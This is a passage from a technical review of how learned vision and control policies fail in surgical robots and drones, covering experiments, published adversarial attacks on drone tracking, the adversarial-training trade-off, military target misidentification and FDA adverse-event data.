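The researchers' experiments show how much a policy depends on good depth information. They started with MASt3R, a network trained on internet images to reconstruct scenes in 3D. In surgical images, it failed to reconstruct either the instruments or the organ surface. They retrained it on 30,000 pairs of synthetic surgical images, together with real recordings. With the retrained network, the policy picked up a peg from a silicone liver in ten of ten attempts in one area and eight of ten across a wider area with more variation in depth. With the original network, it succeeded in two of ten and none of ten, respectively. The robot could roughly find the peg but often closed its jaws beside it.

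Sheng and colleagues also trained ACT, a policy using the action chunking described earlier, on the endoscope images without the 3D network. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts in the first area and two of ten in the wider one. ACT tended to reach toward the area where about two-thirds of the training pegs had been, even when the peg was elsewhere.

Depth also causes trouble in open surgery, where there is room for more cameras. After each stitch, an assistant catches the loose thread and pulls it tight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained an inexpensive robot arm to do this on a silicone skin pad. They recorded 160 demonstrations, less than an hour of motion, and trained four policies on them. ACT and a diffusion policy learned from these demonstrations alone. SmolVLA and π0 are vision-language-action models, networks that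 others had already trained on large collections of images, text and robot movements. The arm had one camera mounted on it and another at the side. Each policy made 20 attempts in each of these conditions:

| Policy | Both cameras | Arm camera only | Side camera only | Both cameras, surgical drape removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
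| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 45% | 15% | 50% |

With both cameras, the gripper missed the thread because of a depth error in 20 to 35% of attempts, depending on the policy. This was the most common failure for every policy except ACT, for which sideways errors were equally common. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to between 40 and 65%. More demonstrations removed much of the aimless movement that Wang and colleagues saw in policies with little training, but the depth errors remained. They conclude that the cameras didn't supply enough information about a thin, faint thread, however many demonstrations were used in training.

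They counted stopping short of the thread and reaching past it as the same failure. In a patient, stopping short would usually only waste time, but reaching past the thread could drive the gripper into tissue. The 20 to 35% is therefore how often the gripper missed the thread, and the share of those misses that could hurt someone is unknown.

Removing the blue surgical drape exposed the table and clutter around the skin pad. The task was the same, but ACT now misjudged the depth in 70% of attempts, perhaps because it had used the drape to judge distance. The diffusion policy made no sensible attempt in 90% of its trials. Changing the tissue behind the instruments lowered the segmentation networks' scores by only a few hundredths of a point. The tests are too different to compare directly, but engineers can't assume that a policy will tolerate a change of background just because a vision network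 does.

Wang and colleagues then let π0 assist a surgeon with real stitching on a phantom, an artificial model of anatomy. It handled 23 of 25 stitches (92%), compared with 75% when it worked alone. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres toward the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants, so some errors no longer caused failures. The higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that the policy had become more accurate. In the other two stitches, the gripper was so far off that the surgeon had to put an instrument down and correct it by hand.

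### From phantom to real tissue

Demonstrations are easy to record on a phantom because researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times and the robot records every movement exactly, but a phantom doesn't look much like the inside of a patient. Surgical videos show real patients, but they rarely come with a record of how the instruments moved. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined phantom demonstrations with surgical videos. Its software fits a computer model of the instrument to each video frame and takes the change from one frame to the next as the movement. For the instrument that grips the needle, the estimated position was wrong by 6.3 mm on average. This affects the movement estimates less than the positions, because subtracting one position from the next removes any constant offset, but errors that vary between frames remain.

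The researchers tested three policies on picking up a surgical needle with a dVRK robot: ACT, π0, and Gr00t-H, a vision-language-action model already trained on a large set of surgical robot data. Each policy had 20 attempts on the suture pad used for the phantom demonstrations, 20 on pig liver and gallbladder, and 20 on chicken breast with fake blood.

| Policy | Training demonstrations | Suture pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken with fake blood |
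|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 500 phantom | 17/20 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| ACT | 1,000 phantom | 19/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 |
| ACT | 500 phantom + 500 video | 17/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| π0 | 500 phantom | 12/20 | 2/20 | 1/20 |
| π0 | 1,000 phantom | 13/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| π0 | 500 phantom + 500 video | 10/20 | 5/20 | 1/20 |
| Gr00t-H | 500 phantom | 19/20 | 8/20 | 4/20 |
| Gr00t-H | 1,000 phantom | 18/20 | 5/20 | 4/20 |
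| Gr00t-H | 500 phantom + 500 video | 17/20 | 10/20 | 7/20 |

ACT trained on 1,000 phantom demonstrations tied with one version of Gr00t-H for the best score on the suture pad, 19 out of 20, but was nearly useless on tissue. A developer could not have foreseen this from the pad score. Doubling the phantom training didn't help any of the three policies on tissue. Their combined score on pig tissue fell from 11 to 5 out of 60, though the drop could be partly due to chance.

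Replacing the second 500 phantom demonstrations with video helped ACT most, raising its successes on pig tissue from 0 to 10. Gr00t-H gained less, probably because it had already learned from surgical data. π0 remained the weakest, although it had been the best policy in the suture-following study. A ranking from one surgical task evidently doesn't hold for another.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether images of real tissue were enough to improve the policies. They trained the policies on the same videos with every movement label set to zero. Averaged over both kinds of tissue, the success rate was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with 500 phantom demonstrations alone, compared with 16.7 points higher when the estimated movements were included. So information about how instruments move over tissue helped the policies, even though the movement estimates were rough.

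In another version, a separate network located the needle at the start and gave the policy the needle's position and direction. This version had the best results on tissue, with Gr00t-H succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on pig and 9 of 20 on chicken.

The gap between a test setting and real tissue is sometimes smaller. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that ran the same surgical task in simulation and on a real robot. The success rate on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. ACT's 95-point fall from phantom to pig was much larger, but moving from a phantom to tissue is different from moving from a simulator to a real robot.

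### Cutting the wrong structure

Chen and colleagues' second task was to cut a clipped duct or artery beside a gallbladder, where mistaking one structure for another can do serious harm. Some policies trained only on 700 phantom demonstrations, while others also trained on 700 video episodes of the same step on pig gallbladders. In normal specimens outside the body, the added video raised ACT's score from 3 to 14 out of 20, π0's from 0 to 7 and Gr00t-H's from 4 to 11. These specimens resembled the video in that the cystic duct was on the left of the image.

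The researchers also tried specimens in which the duct and the artery had swapped places or were still partly attached to the surrounding tissue. The best policies succeeded 10 times out of 20 on these specimens. Some failures, especially among policies without the video training, came from approaching the wrong tube. Every policy started with clips already on the correct structure, which made the choice easier than it would be earlier in an operation.

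Kim and colleagues trained *SRT-H* on real tissue from the start, and it had to place the clips itself. *ImitateCholec* (2026), a public dataset of the same procedure, gives an idea of how much work such training takes. It contains about 20 hours of data, with more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 operations on pig gallbladders outside the body, and divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks.

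In *SRT-H*, a high-level policy takes in images and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction. A low-level policy turns that instruction into arm movements. If the arm goes astray, the correction can be to move it back before continuing. Kim and colleagues report that this arrangement made the robot better at recovering from poor positions, which they consider unavoidable in realistic surgery.

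The robot's eight completed specimens therefore include runs in which it made mistakes and corrected them. The "100% accuracy" reported by Electronics360, a trade publication, is the share of procedures completed, and a policy can make several wrong movements and still complete a procedure. A robot with a sizeable failure rate could also succeed in eight out of eight attempts. Electronics360 also notes that the robot took longer than a human surgeon.

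Self-correction works only while the robot can still undo the mistake. An arm that reaches toward the wrong duct can move back, but it cannot undo a cut. The high-level policy must detect the mistake before the scissors close, and it will not do so if it has also misidentified the duct. A separate failure detector would help only if it didn't misidentify the duct too.

### Unfinished tasks and damaged tissue

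Most of these studies would record the same failure whether the robot hovered above the needle without picking it up or missed the needle and stabbed the liver.

In the cutting task, Chen and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the robot made the intended cut without hurting other tissue, and the operator stopped any trial that seemed likely to cause damage. But a trial also failed if it took more than 40 seconds, and the researchers don't report how many trials failed for each reason. ACT's six failures on normal tissue could all have been slow and harmless, or they could all have been cuts in the wrong place. Even six misplaced cuts would understate what an unattended robot might do, since the operator was there to stop this one.

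The other studies say less about harm:

- Sheng and colleagues had their policy separate a gallbladder from a liver, and it succeeded in six of ten attempts. ACT and a diffusion policy failed all ten. To keep the specimens usable, the robot made the cutting motion without actually cutting, so the failures left no wounds to measure. The policy sometimes had trouble finding the edge between the gallbladder and the liver, and with a live blade such an error could injure either organ.
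- Wang and colleagues counted whether the gripper caught the thread. They didn't assess how hard it pulled, and they explain that silicone doesn't behave enough like tissue for that. Too strong a pull could tear a stitch out of a patient.
- Kim and colleagues' main result is the number of completed procedures.
- The segmentation competition and SAIS involved no contact between a learned policy and tissue.

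The live rabbit operations come closest to measuring harm, but the survival of four animals under a surgeon's supervision is weak evidence of how often the policy would injure a patient if it worked alone. There are no comparable results from people. Shahid and colleagues found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating by itself on a living human.

An approval decision would require knowing, for each trial, at least whether the robot finished and what happened to the tissue. Researchers could assess the effect on tissue even in a dead organ by measuring how far a cut was from the intended line, how deep it went and how much force the instrument applied. Without those measurements, they might see the same improvement whether a policy had become more cautious or more accurate.

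### What tests outside the body leave out

Ex vivo tissue, meaning real tissue outside a living body, doesn't bleed as a patient does. If a robot nicks a vessel in it, the image hardly changes and the robot can carry on. In a patient, blood from the nick would cover the structures that the robot needs to see. In Ding and colleagues' tests, fake blood lowered nnU-Net's Dice score from 0.970 to 0.752. One small cut in the wrong place could therefore cause a series of vision errors, which could lead to more wrong cuts. Pouring fake blood over chicken tests whether a policy can work in a bloody scene, but not what happens when the policy's own mistakes cause the bleeding, so success rates from dead tissue probably miss some of the worst outcomes.

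A specimen on a table also stays still, whereas a patient's liver and gallbladder move with each breath. Suppose the tissue moves 10 mm and back during a four-second breath, an average speed of 5 mm/s. Under Chen and colleagues' policies, the robot carried out 20 movements before computing new ones, and the training recordings contained 30 movements a second. At that pace, the robot would follow each plan for about 0.7 s before updating it, and the tissue would move more than 3 mm in that time. This would use up the 2 mm clearance from the earlier example even if the plan was perfect when it was made.

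Specimens vary less than patients. A patient who needs a gallbladder removed often has inflammation, scar tissue or gallstones, and these can hide the ducts or stick them together. Pigs raised for meat are mostly young and healthy. Chen and colleagues tested some of this variation with swapped and partly hidden ducts, and the best success rate fell from 70% to 50%. A patient may also have both unusual anatomy and inflammation, a combination none of these experiments tested.

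The equipment may also have to change. Kim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mounted extra cameras near the tips of the instruments. Sheng and colleagues point out that an instrument carrying such a camera can't fit through the narrow tube that surgeons use to enter the abdomen. They also left a policy that uses these cameras out of their gallbladder test, because water or blood could damage the cameras. Designers who remove the cameras will have to retrain and retest the policy. In the suture-following study, removing either camera lowered the success rate of all four policies. The rate for π0 fell from 75% to 45% without one camera and to 15% without the other.

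## Errors of learned vision and flight in drones

The light, weather and background can change during a single outdoor flight. A drone has to lift its own cameras and computer, so both are usually small. Its networks may do several jobs, and the harm from an error depends on which job it affects.

### Obstacle avoidance

An obstacle-avoidance network usually outputs a depth map, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows, or a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to obstacles. A planner then steers the drone around the obstacles. Some learned policies output a speed and a turning rate directly. If the network misses an obstacle, the drone may fly into it, and the impact or the falling drone can injure someone.

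Thin wires are hard to detect because they cover so little of the image. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe a racing drone whose camera spreads 820 pixels over a 155-degree view, or about five pixels per degree. At 10 m, a cable 1 cm thick covers about a third of a pixel. It fills a whole pixel only within about 3 m, but the example drone used earlier, flying at 10 m/s, needs 12 m to stop. A network may detect the cable sooner because a long straight line leaves a faint trace across many pixels, but that trace easily disappears against trees. A lens with a narrower view would show the cable from further away but show less of the surroundings.

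At night the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the image whenever the drone turns. Turning at 100 degrees a second during a 20-millisecond exposure smears the image by 2 degrees, or about ten pixels on the same camera. Low sun can turn part of the image white. A raindrop on the lens distorts the same patch in frame after frame, so it tends to cause the long gaps in detection that are most dangerous. More training can't restore the detail lost in these cases, as Ding and colleagues found with instruments in low light.

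Unfamiliar terrain can cause errors even when the image is sharp. A network trained in leafy summer woodland might not recognise bare winter branches as obstacles. This problem is called distribution shift, and training on winter footage could help.

A drone may also be unable to detect a certain kind of obstacle. Bahnam and colleagues' drone recognised the gates of its racecourse but not other aircraft, so a higher score for recognising gates would not have prevented its collision in a race between four autonomous drones. It took off first, caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them.

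### Tracking a person or vehicle

Many camera drones can follow a person, and *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how they usually do it. The user selects the target in one image, and a network searches each new image for the closest match. The network outputs several possible boxes for the target, each with a confidence score, and the drone uses the box with the highest score. The drone then turns to keep the box centred in the image and moves forward or back to keep it the same size.

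The size of the box stands in for distance. If a target of width W is at distance d, and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the box is

w = f·W/d

pixels wide. The drone doesn't know W, so it assumes that W stays constant and treats every change in w as a change in d. If the network puts the box around only a quarter of the target's width, a drone that was following from 12 m will approach to 3 m before the box regains its original size.

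A drone's tracking network can fail without an attacker. Suppose a drone controls its distance from a person by the height of the box the network draws around them, and the person walks behind a parked car. If the network boxes only the head and shoulders, the person will seem farther away and the drone will move closer, perhaps toward the car, without its software detecting an error. Dusk, rain or a crowd of similarly dressed people can also make the network switch to the wrong person. Losing the target altogether is often less dangerous, since the drone can hover until the operator selects the target again.

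Small drones that follow closely have little room for such errors. Two of the models that Xie and colleagues tested follow a person from about 2 m away, so halving the box would bring them within 1 m of the person's face.

### Choosing a landing site

A network that chooses landing sites typically labels each pixel from a downward-facing camera with a class such as grass, road, water or person, or gives each patch of ground a safety score. The planner then searches for a large enough patch labelled or scored as safe. The owner may lose the drone if the network mistakes water for tarmac, and the drone may land on a person the network fails to detect.

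People look very small from above. In images from a camera like the racing drone's, a person with shoulders half a metre wide is about three pixels across from 50 m up and 15 pixels across from 10 m. If the person covers six pixels in an image of about 500,000, a network can label the person as grass and still get 99.99% of the pixels right. To measure the risk of a drone landing on people, engineers therefore have to count missed people separately from pixel accuracy.

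Checking the site again during the descent helps, because a person on the ground looks larger in the image as the drone gets closer. But the propellers can blow up dust, snow or dry leaves in the last few metres, when the view matters most. Snow covering a ditch, wet tarmac reflecting the sky, or tall grass that looks like a lawn can mislead the network from any height. Because accepting a bad site can injure someone, while rejecting a good one uses up battery, a cautious designer tolerates many false rejections as long as the drone has enough charge to keep looking.

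### Learned flight policies

Drone racing provides some of the best-documented failure counts for learned flight, because the drones fly the same course repeatedly. Bahnam and colleagues' drone won an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi that required two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide. It reached 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) and beat three human world champions in knockout rounds.

The drone uses two networks. The first outlines the gates in the camera image. Conventional software then finds the gates' corners and calculates the drone's position from them. A Kalman filter combines this position with the motion sensors' measurements, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain. The second network, the learned policy, receives the estimated position, speed and tilt and outputs commands for the four motors 500 times a second.

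The team trained several policies, some faster and some more cautious. The most reliable completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), and Bahnam and colleagues attributed most of the mishaps to development or hardware problems. A faster policy, which won the main time trial, completed five of seven flights. Both crashes happened because sharp turns and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity. The readings became so inaccurate that the filter lost track of the drone's position, and the policy steered accurately from a wrong position estimate.

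The researchers then made the software replace implausible readings with predictions from a model of the drone. The policy completed all three flights with this correction, after completing two of four without it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a drone that crashed half the time would still complete three flights in a row one time in eight. The researchers also applied the correction to recordings of the failed flights, and the corrected data showed the drone heading for the gate it hit.

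Corrupted images caused two more crashes. A long camera cable bent under acceleration and picked up interference from other hardware, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted, because the software discarded gate corners that didn't fit its predictions. In one flight the camera failed completely and the drone crashed. In another, with 75% of the images corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. At 20 m/s, a drone covers 25 m in 1.25 seconds. If its estimate of its sideways speed is wrong by 1 m/s, it drifts 1.25 m off course in that time, while the edge of a gate is 0.75 m from its centre.

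Crashes can also cause later errors by changing the angle of the camera, which sat on a flexible mount. An error of 2 degrees shifts the apparent position of a gate 10 m away by about 35 cm. After a crash or repair, the team flew a lap with one of the safer policies and used the recording to correct the camera angle.

Simulation predicted the real lap times well but the crash rates less accurately, because the simulator didn't reproduce the errors in vision and position that occasionally caused real crashes. Each policy completed about 90% of 100 simulated flights, even when the researchers varied the simulated drone's properties by up to 30%.

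These failure rates don't apply to a delivery drone. The team chose speeds close to the hardware's limits, and the results of the knockout rounds list no finishing time for any of the three human opponents, or for the drone in the final. But the drone flew indoors on a known course, without rain, low sun or pedestrians. A slower drone in a street would have more time to recover from an error but would encounter many more kinds of scenes.

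*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) replaced more of the conventional software with a single learned policy that receives masks of the gates and outputs motor commands. The policy flew a real drone at up to 21 m/s, though top speed doesn't show how often a drone crashes. It also coped with poor masks and changed its path as the battery ran down. It doesn't use the accelerometer, so it can't fail as the Abu Dhabi drone did, but it still depends on a known course and on another network to outline the gates. Engineers can inspect the policy's internal estimate of the drone's position, which would help them find the cause of a crash.

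Language-conditioned policies also take an instruction in words. Lykov, Serpiva and colleagues (2025), in *CognitiveDrone*, tested such policies in simulation on tasks that required recognising people, understanding symbols or reasoning. A policy made for racing succeeded in 31.3% of the tasks, their own policy in 59.6%, and a version of it with an additional reasoning model in 77.2%. A drone can fail these tasks by misunderstanding the instruction as well as by flying badly, so the failure rates are not crash rates. A drone that flies smoothly to the wrong place can be dangerous, and a safeguard that only checks for obstacles would not stop it.

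### Altering a drone's images from inside

Researchers have also deliberately made drones fail, in many experiments by changing the image data after the camera has recorded it. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this to a simulated drone that used a learned policy and depth images to fly through an obstacle course. Changes that a person would hardly notice reduced the share of courses completed from 97% to 35%, though an incomplete course does not necessarily mean a collision.

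In one simulation from *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022), a drone used an object-detection network to follow a car. Without interference, it never collided in 50 runs. When the researchers altered every image to move the box that the network drew around the car, the drone collided in up to 76% of runs. When they altered about 55% of the images, it collided in 52% of runs. Another method altered 32% of the images and caused no collisions.

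The attacking software had trained in the same simulated scene, and the 50 runs were the last ten of 200 practice runs in each of five training sessions. A real attacker would rarely get so many attempts against the same drone. Yoon and colleagues also tested the attack on a small indoor drone that was following a bottle. The drone sent its video over wifi to a desktop computer, where the attacking software altered the images. The drone crashed after the software had trained for ten minutes. This single crash shows that the attack can work on a real drone, but not how often it would succeed.

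The attacker in this study is malicious software with access to the drone's images. An attacker with that much access might find it easier to change the movement commands directly, but if it alters the images instead, the drone's own guidance steers, so a simple check for unauthorised commands would find nothing. The 76% figure is best read as a measure of how much damage wrong perception can do once an attacker controls it, not of how often attackers gain that control.

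In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) gave their attacker even more access. Their simulated drone used a printed marker on the roof of a ground vehicle to follow the vehicle or land on it. The attacker could change the drone's camera images and its position and motion sensor readings. By keeping the false images and readings consistent with each other and with the way a drone can move, the researchers drew the drone up to 3 m away from the vehicle it was following and 1 m from the marker it was supposed to land on. Two anomaly detectors raised alarms at about 1% of time steps, no more often than without an attack.

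When the researchers altered only the images, the camera and the other sensors gave different positions for the drone. At a deviation of 0.4 m, the conventional detector raised an alarm 79% of the time in one of the two tasks and 65% in the other. Independent sensors therefore make an attack considerably harder, provided the attacker can't tamper with them too. The vision software was a conventional marker detector, so the result doesn't depend on any weakness of neural networks, and replacing the camera's images would also lead a drone with perfect perception astray.

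### Printed patterns and real flights

An attacker who can't get into a drone's software can still put something in front of its camera. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed attaching a printed pattern to a second drone and flying it into the first drone's view. The network they targeted estimates a person's position relative to a small drone so that the drone can follow the person. The researchers knew all of the network's weights and tested the attack without flying a drone. They inserted the pattern digitally into stored images, which moved the network's estimate toward a position they had chosen.

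*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) followed this up with two real drones. The attacking drone tried to lead the other along a curve that extended half a metre to either side. The measure was the victim's average distance from that curve:

| In the flight space | Average distance from the attacker's chosen path |
|---|---|
| Person and victim drone | 0.57 m |
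| Attacking drone and victim drone | 0.47 m |
| Person, attacking drone and victim drone | 0.34 m |

The attack drew the victim drone away from the person, but only modestly. When no person competed with the attacker, the attack reduced the distance by only 10 cm compared with no attack. The smaller distance in the last row is partly due to the path the person happened to walk, and in the second half of that flight the victim drone began responding to the person again. The printed pattern also caused so much air resistance that the attacking drone couldn't fly fast.

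Xie and colleagues carried out a more realistic physical test. They printed patterns on umbrellas, which the person being followed opened toward the drone. The patterns made the tracking network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone came closer. The researchers tested three commercial drones, with ten flights each, and had no access to the drones' software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
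|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

The researchers chose 9 m as the range of a net gun, 6 m as the range of a known attack on drone cameras, and 0.5 m as the distance at which the person could hit the drone with the umbrella. They counted reaching 0.5 m as a crash, and they also saw drones collide at speed while trying to catch up with a target that seemed to be moving away. The two lightest drones may lack checks that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has. The true rates are uncertain because each drone had only ten flights. A result of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and even none out of ten is compatible with a true rate of one in four.

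The attacker in this test needs only an umbrella, but must be the person the drone is following. The attack worked better when that person crouched to hide their whole body behind the umbrella. Only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and it had a roughly human shape. Xie and colleagues point out that the attack could help a criminal bring down a police drone or help someone stop a drone being used to stalk them. They told the manufacturers about the weakness before publishing.

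The team also reports a 100% success rate against tracking networks whose details it knew, but this figure should be read with caution. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone by hand toward the umbrella until the box regained its original size. Success meant bringing the drone within 9 m, and some trials started closer than that, since the seven starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m. The results for 0.5 m are more informative. Two patterns designed to keep working at close range brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial, and the other four never did.

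In tests on recorded video, the researchers measured how often a pattern shrank the box enough, averaging over strict and lenient definitions of "enough". A pattern aimed at a known network scored 53.6% on average with familiar people and places, and 34.0% when both were new. The human-shaped umbrella that later fooled the commercial drones had scored only 18.2% against networks it wasn't designed for. It may have worked better in flight partly because the drone operates in a closed loop. The drone processes many images in a single flight, and each time it moves closer, the pattern looks larger and clearer. A low success rate on individual images therefore doesn't show that a drone is safe.

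An umbrella printed with an ordinary photograph of the person scored 36.0% in the video tests, slightly more than the simplest version of the designed patterns, at 33.9%. The photograph's score dropped to 12.6% with a new person and a new place. A tracking network can evidently make the same mistake with a picture that nobody designed to fool it, such as a life-size figure on an advertisement.

Other evidence on printed patterns is mixed. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports success rates above 80% for patterns designed to work at different heights, angles and light levels. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites work showing that the same pattern can have quite different effects on different cameras, because cameras process colour and sharpness differently. According to the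 survey, researchers have no standard test for small drones that includes physical attacks, so results from different groups are hard to compare.

### The case against adversarial training

A common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered images, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. The network learns to give the same answer for slightly different versions of an image. This usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images, because it can no longer rely on some of the fine details that distinguish one scene from another.

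Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argued that this drawback can make a robot less safe overall. They proved that adversarial training tends to produce controllers with brief errors, persistent errors, and errors that appear only under particular conditions. They then found such errors in a safety analysis of a robot trained this way.

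*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested newer training methods on driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The methods improved the trade-off between robustness and accuracy somewhat, but they still reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by about ten times as much as they increased robustness. None of the three tasks involved flying, so the loss of accuracy could be different for a drone.

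The underlying argument is about how often attacks happen. Let p be the share of flights that somebody attacks, g the improvement in the success rate on those flights, and c the loss on all the others. Adversarial training increases the total number of successful flights only if

p·g > (1 − p)·c

The simulated drone of Hickling and colleagues completed 97% of courses normally and 35% under attack. If adversarial training changed these figures to, say, 92% and 80%, the drone's completion rate would rise by 45 percentage points on attacked flights and fall by 5 on the rest. The training would then reduce total failures only if more than one flight in ten were attacked. If attackers interfered with one flight in a thousand, the training would prevent 45 failures in 100,000 flights and cause nearly 5,000 additional ones.

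This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, which biases it against adversarial training. An attacker can choose the moment when a failure does the most harm, such as when a drone is above a crowd, while many ordinary failures end with the drone hovering or turning back. Police and military drones may also be attacked much more often than once in a thousand flights. The 2026 survey of small-drone security is more favourable to adversarial training, reporting that including realistic changes of viewpoint and light makes networks more robust to real-world variation. If that also reduced failures on ordinary flights, c could be small or even negative. Engineers can measure c only by flying the drone both with and without attacks, because it can't be worked out from a higher score on altered images.

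Most adversarial training methods protect networks that sort images into classes, and Xie and colleagues knew of none designed for tracking networks. A tracker fails differently, by putting the box around its target in the wrong place or making it the wrong size.

### Misidentified targets

Some military drones use learned recognition to find targets. In a weapon that selects its own targets, a wrong label can lead to an attack, whereas errors in the functions described so far are dangerous only if they cause a collision or a bad landing. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

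Even an accurate network can select mostly wrong targets if real ones are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are military. Its network recognises 90% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. It labels about 98% of all the vehicles correctly, but it marks nine military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones as targets, so roughly two-thirds of its targets are civilian. If dust or dusk raised the error rate on civilian vehicles to 5%, the network would mark about 50 of them as targets.

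There is little public evidence of how often such errors happen in war. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written for the UN Security Council, describes weapons used in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. The report doesn't establish that a drone chose a target by itself in a particular attack, and it doesn't count misidentified people, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

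The UN Institute for Disarmament Research examined the likely causes of error in *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021). Military systems often have to work with incomplete, poor or deliberately false data, in conditions that differ from those in which engineers developed and tested them. The institute argues that commanders can foresee that such failures will occur but cannot predict which ones or when. During fighting, smoke, rubble and camouflage also change what a camera records, and opponents have good reason to disguise themselves.

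Printed patterns could make these errors worse. According to the 2026 study of aerial vehicle detection, they can make a detector miss a vehicle or misidentify it. A pattern that hides a tank protects its crew, but one that makes a lorry look like a tank could get the lorry's driver killed.

Human approval reduces the danger only if the operator has enough time and information to reject the network's classification. An operator who sees a blurred vehicle inside a box labelled "tank" has little independent evidence of what it is, and may have only seconds to decide. If the drone has lost its data connection, no operator can approve the attack, and the safest design is then for the drone not to attack by default.

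## What accident and malfunction records show

Experiments show how a network can fail, but researchers depend on accident and malfunction reports from manufacturers, hospitals and investigators to learn how often such failures injure people in ordinary use. Most of the surgical robots in these reports had no learned components, so the reports mainly provide a baseline for how often robotic surgery harmed patients before deep learning.

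### Robotic surgery before deep learning

The FDA keeps a public database of suspected problems with medical devices, called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report these problems, and doctors and patients may. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) found 10,624 MAUDE reports on robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 144 were labeled as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions, and the remaining 1,028 had another label or none. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. Nearly half of all the reports didn't include the type of surgery.

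The researchers sorted the malfunctions that affected patients or interrupted operations into five main groups:

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instrument moved or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 |
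| Video or imaging problem | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Failures of a learned policy would most resemble the third group, because the instrument would move in a way the surgeon didn't intend. In these older robots, broken cables or wires caused some of these movements. A hospital could file the same kind of report about a robot with a learned policy, and a researcher counting the reports could not tell a neural network's error from a broken cable.

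Only four of the 144 deaths fall into the five groups of malfunctions. The reports on the other 140 describe none of these malfunctions, and those patients may have died of complications unrelated to the robot.

To compare years, Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the number of events by the number of robotic operations in the United States. Deaths and injuries together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because events are under-reported in MAUDE. They estimated 52.2 deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. A robot's death rate could therefore rise simply because surgeons began using it for harder operations.

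The number of reports that arrive in a given year is a poor guide to safety. In 2013 the FDA received reports of 58 deaths and 938 injuries, about two-thirds of the total for all 14 years. At the usual rate, about 1.2 million operations would produce that many deaths and injuries, but US surgeons performed only 1.74 million robotic operations in the seven years from 2007 to 2013. The rate stayed steady when the researchers sorted events by the date they happened, so many of the 2013 reports must have concerned operations in earlier years.

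### Newer reports and the TruDi case

More recent counts cover all kinds of AI devices, few of which are surgical robots. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That figure may include problems unrelated to neural networks, such as frozen screens, and may miss neural network errors that hospitals didn't recognize.

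Even a report that describes a wrong output may be mistaken. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed or to confused users, but declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

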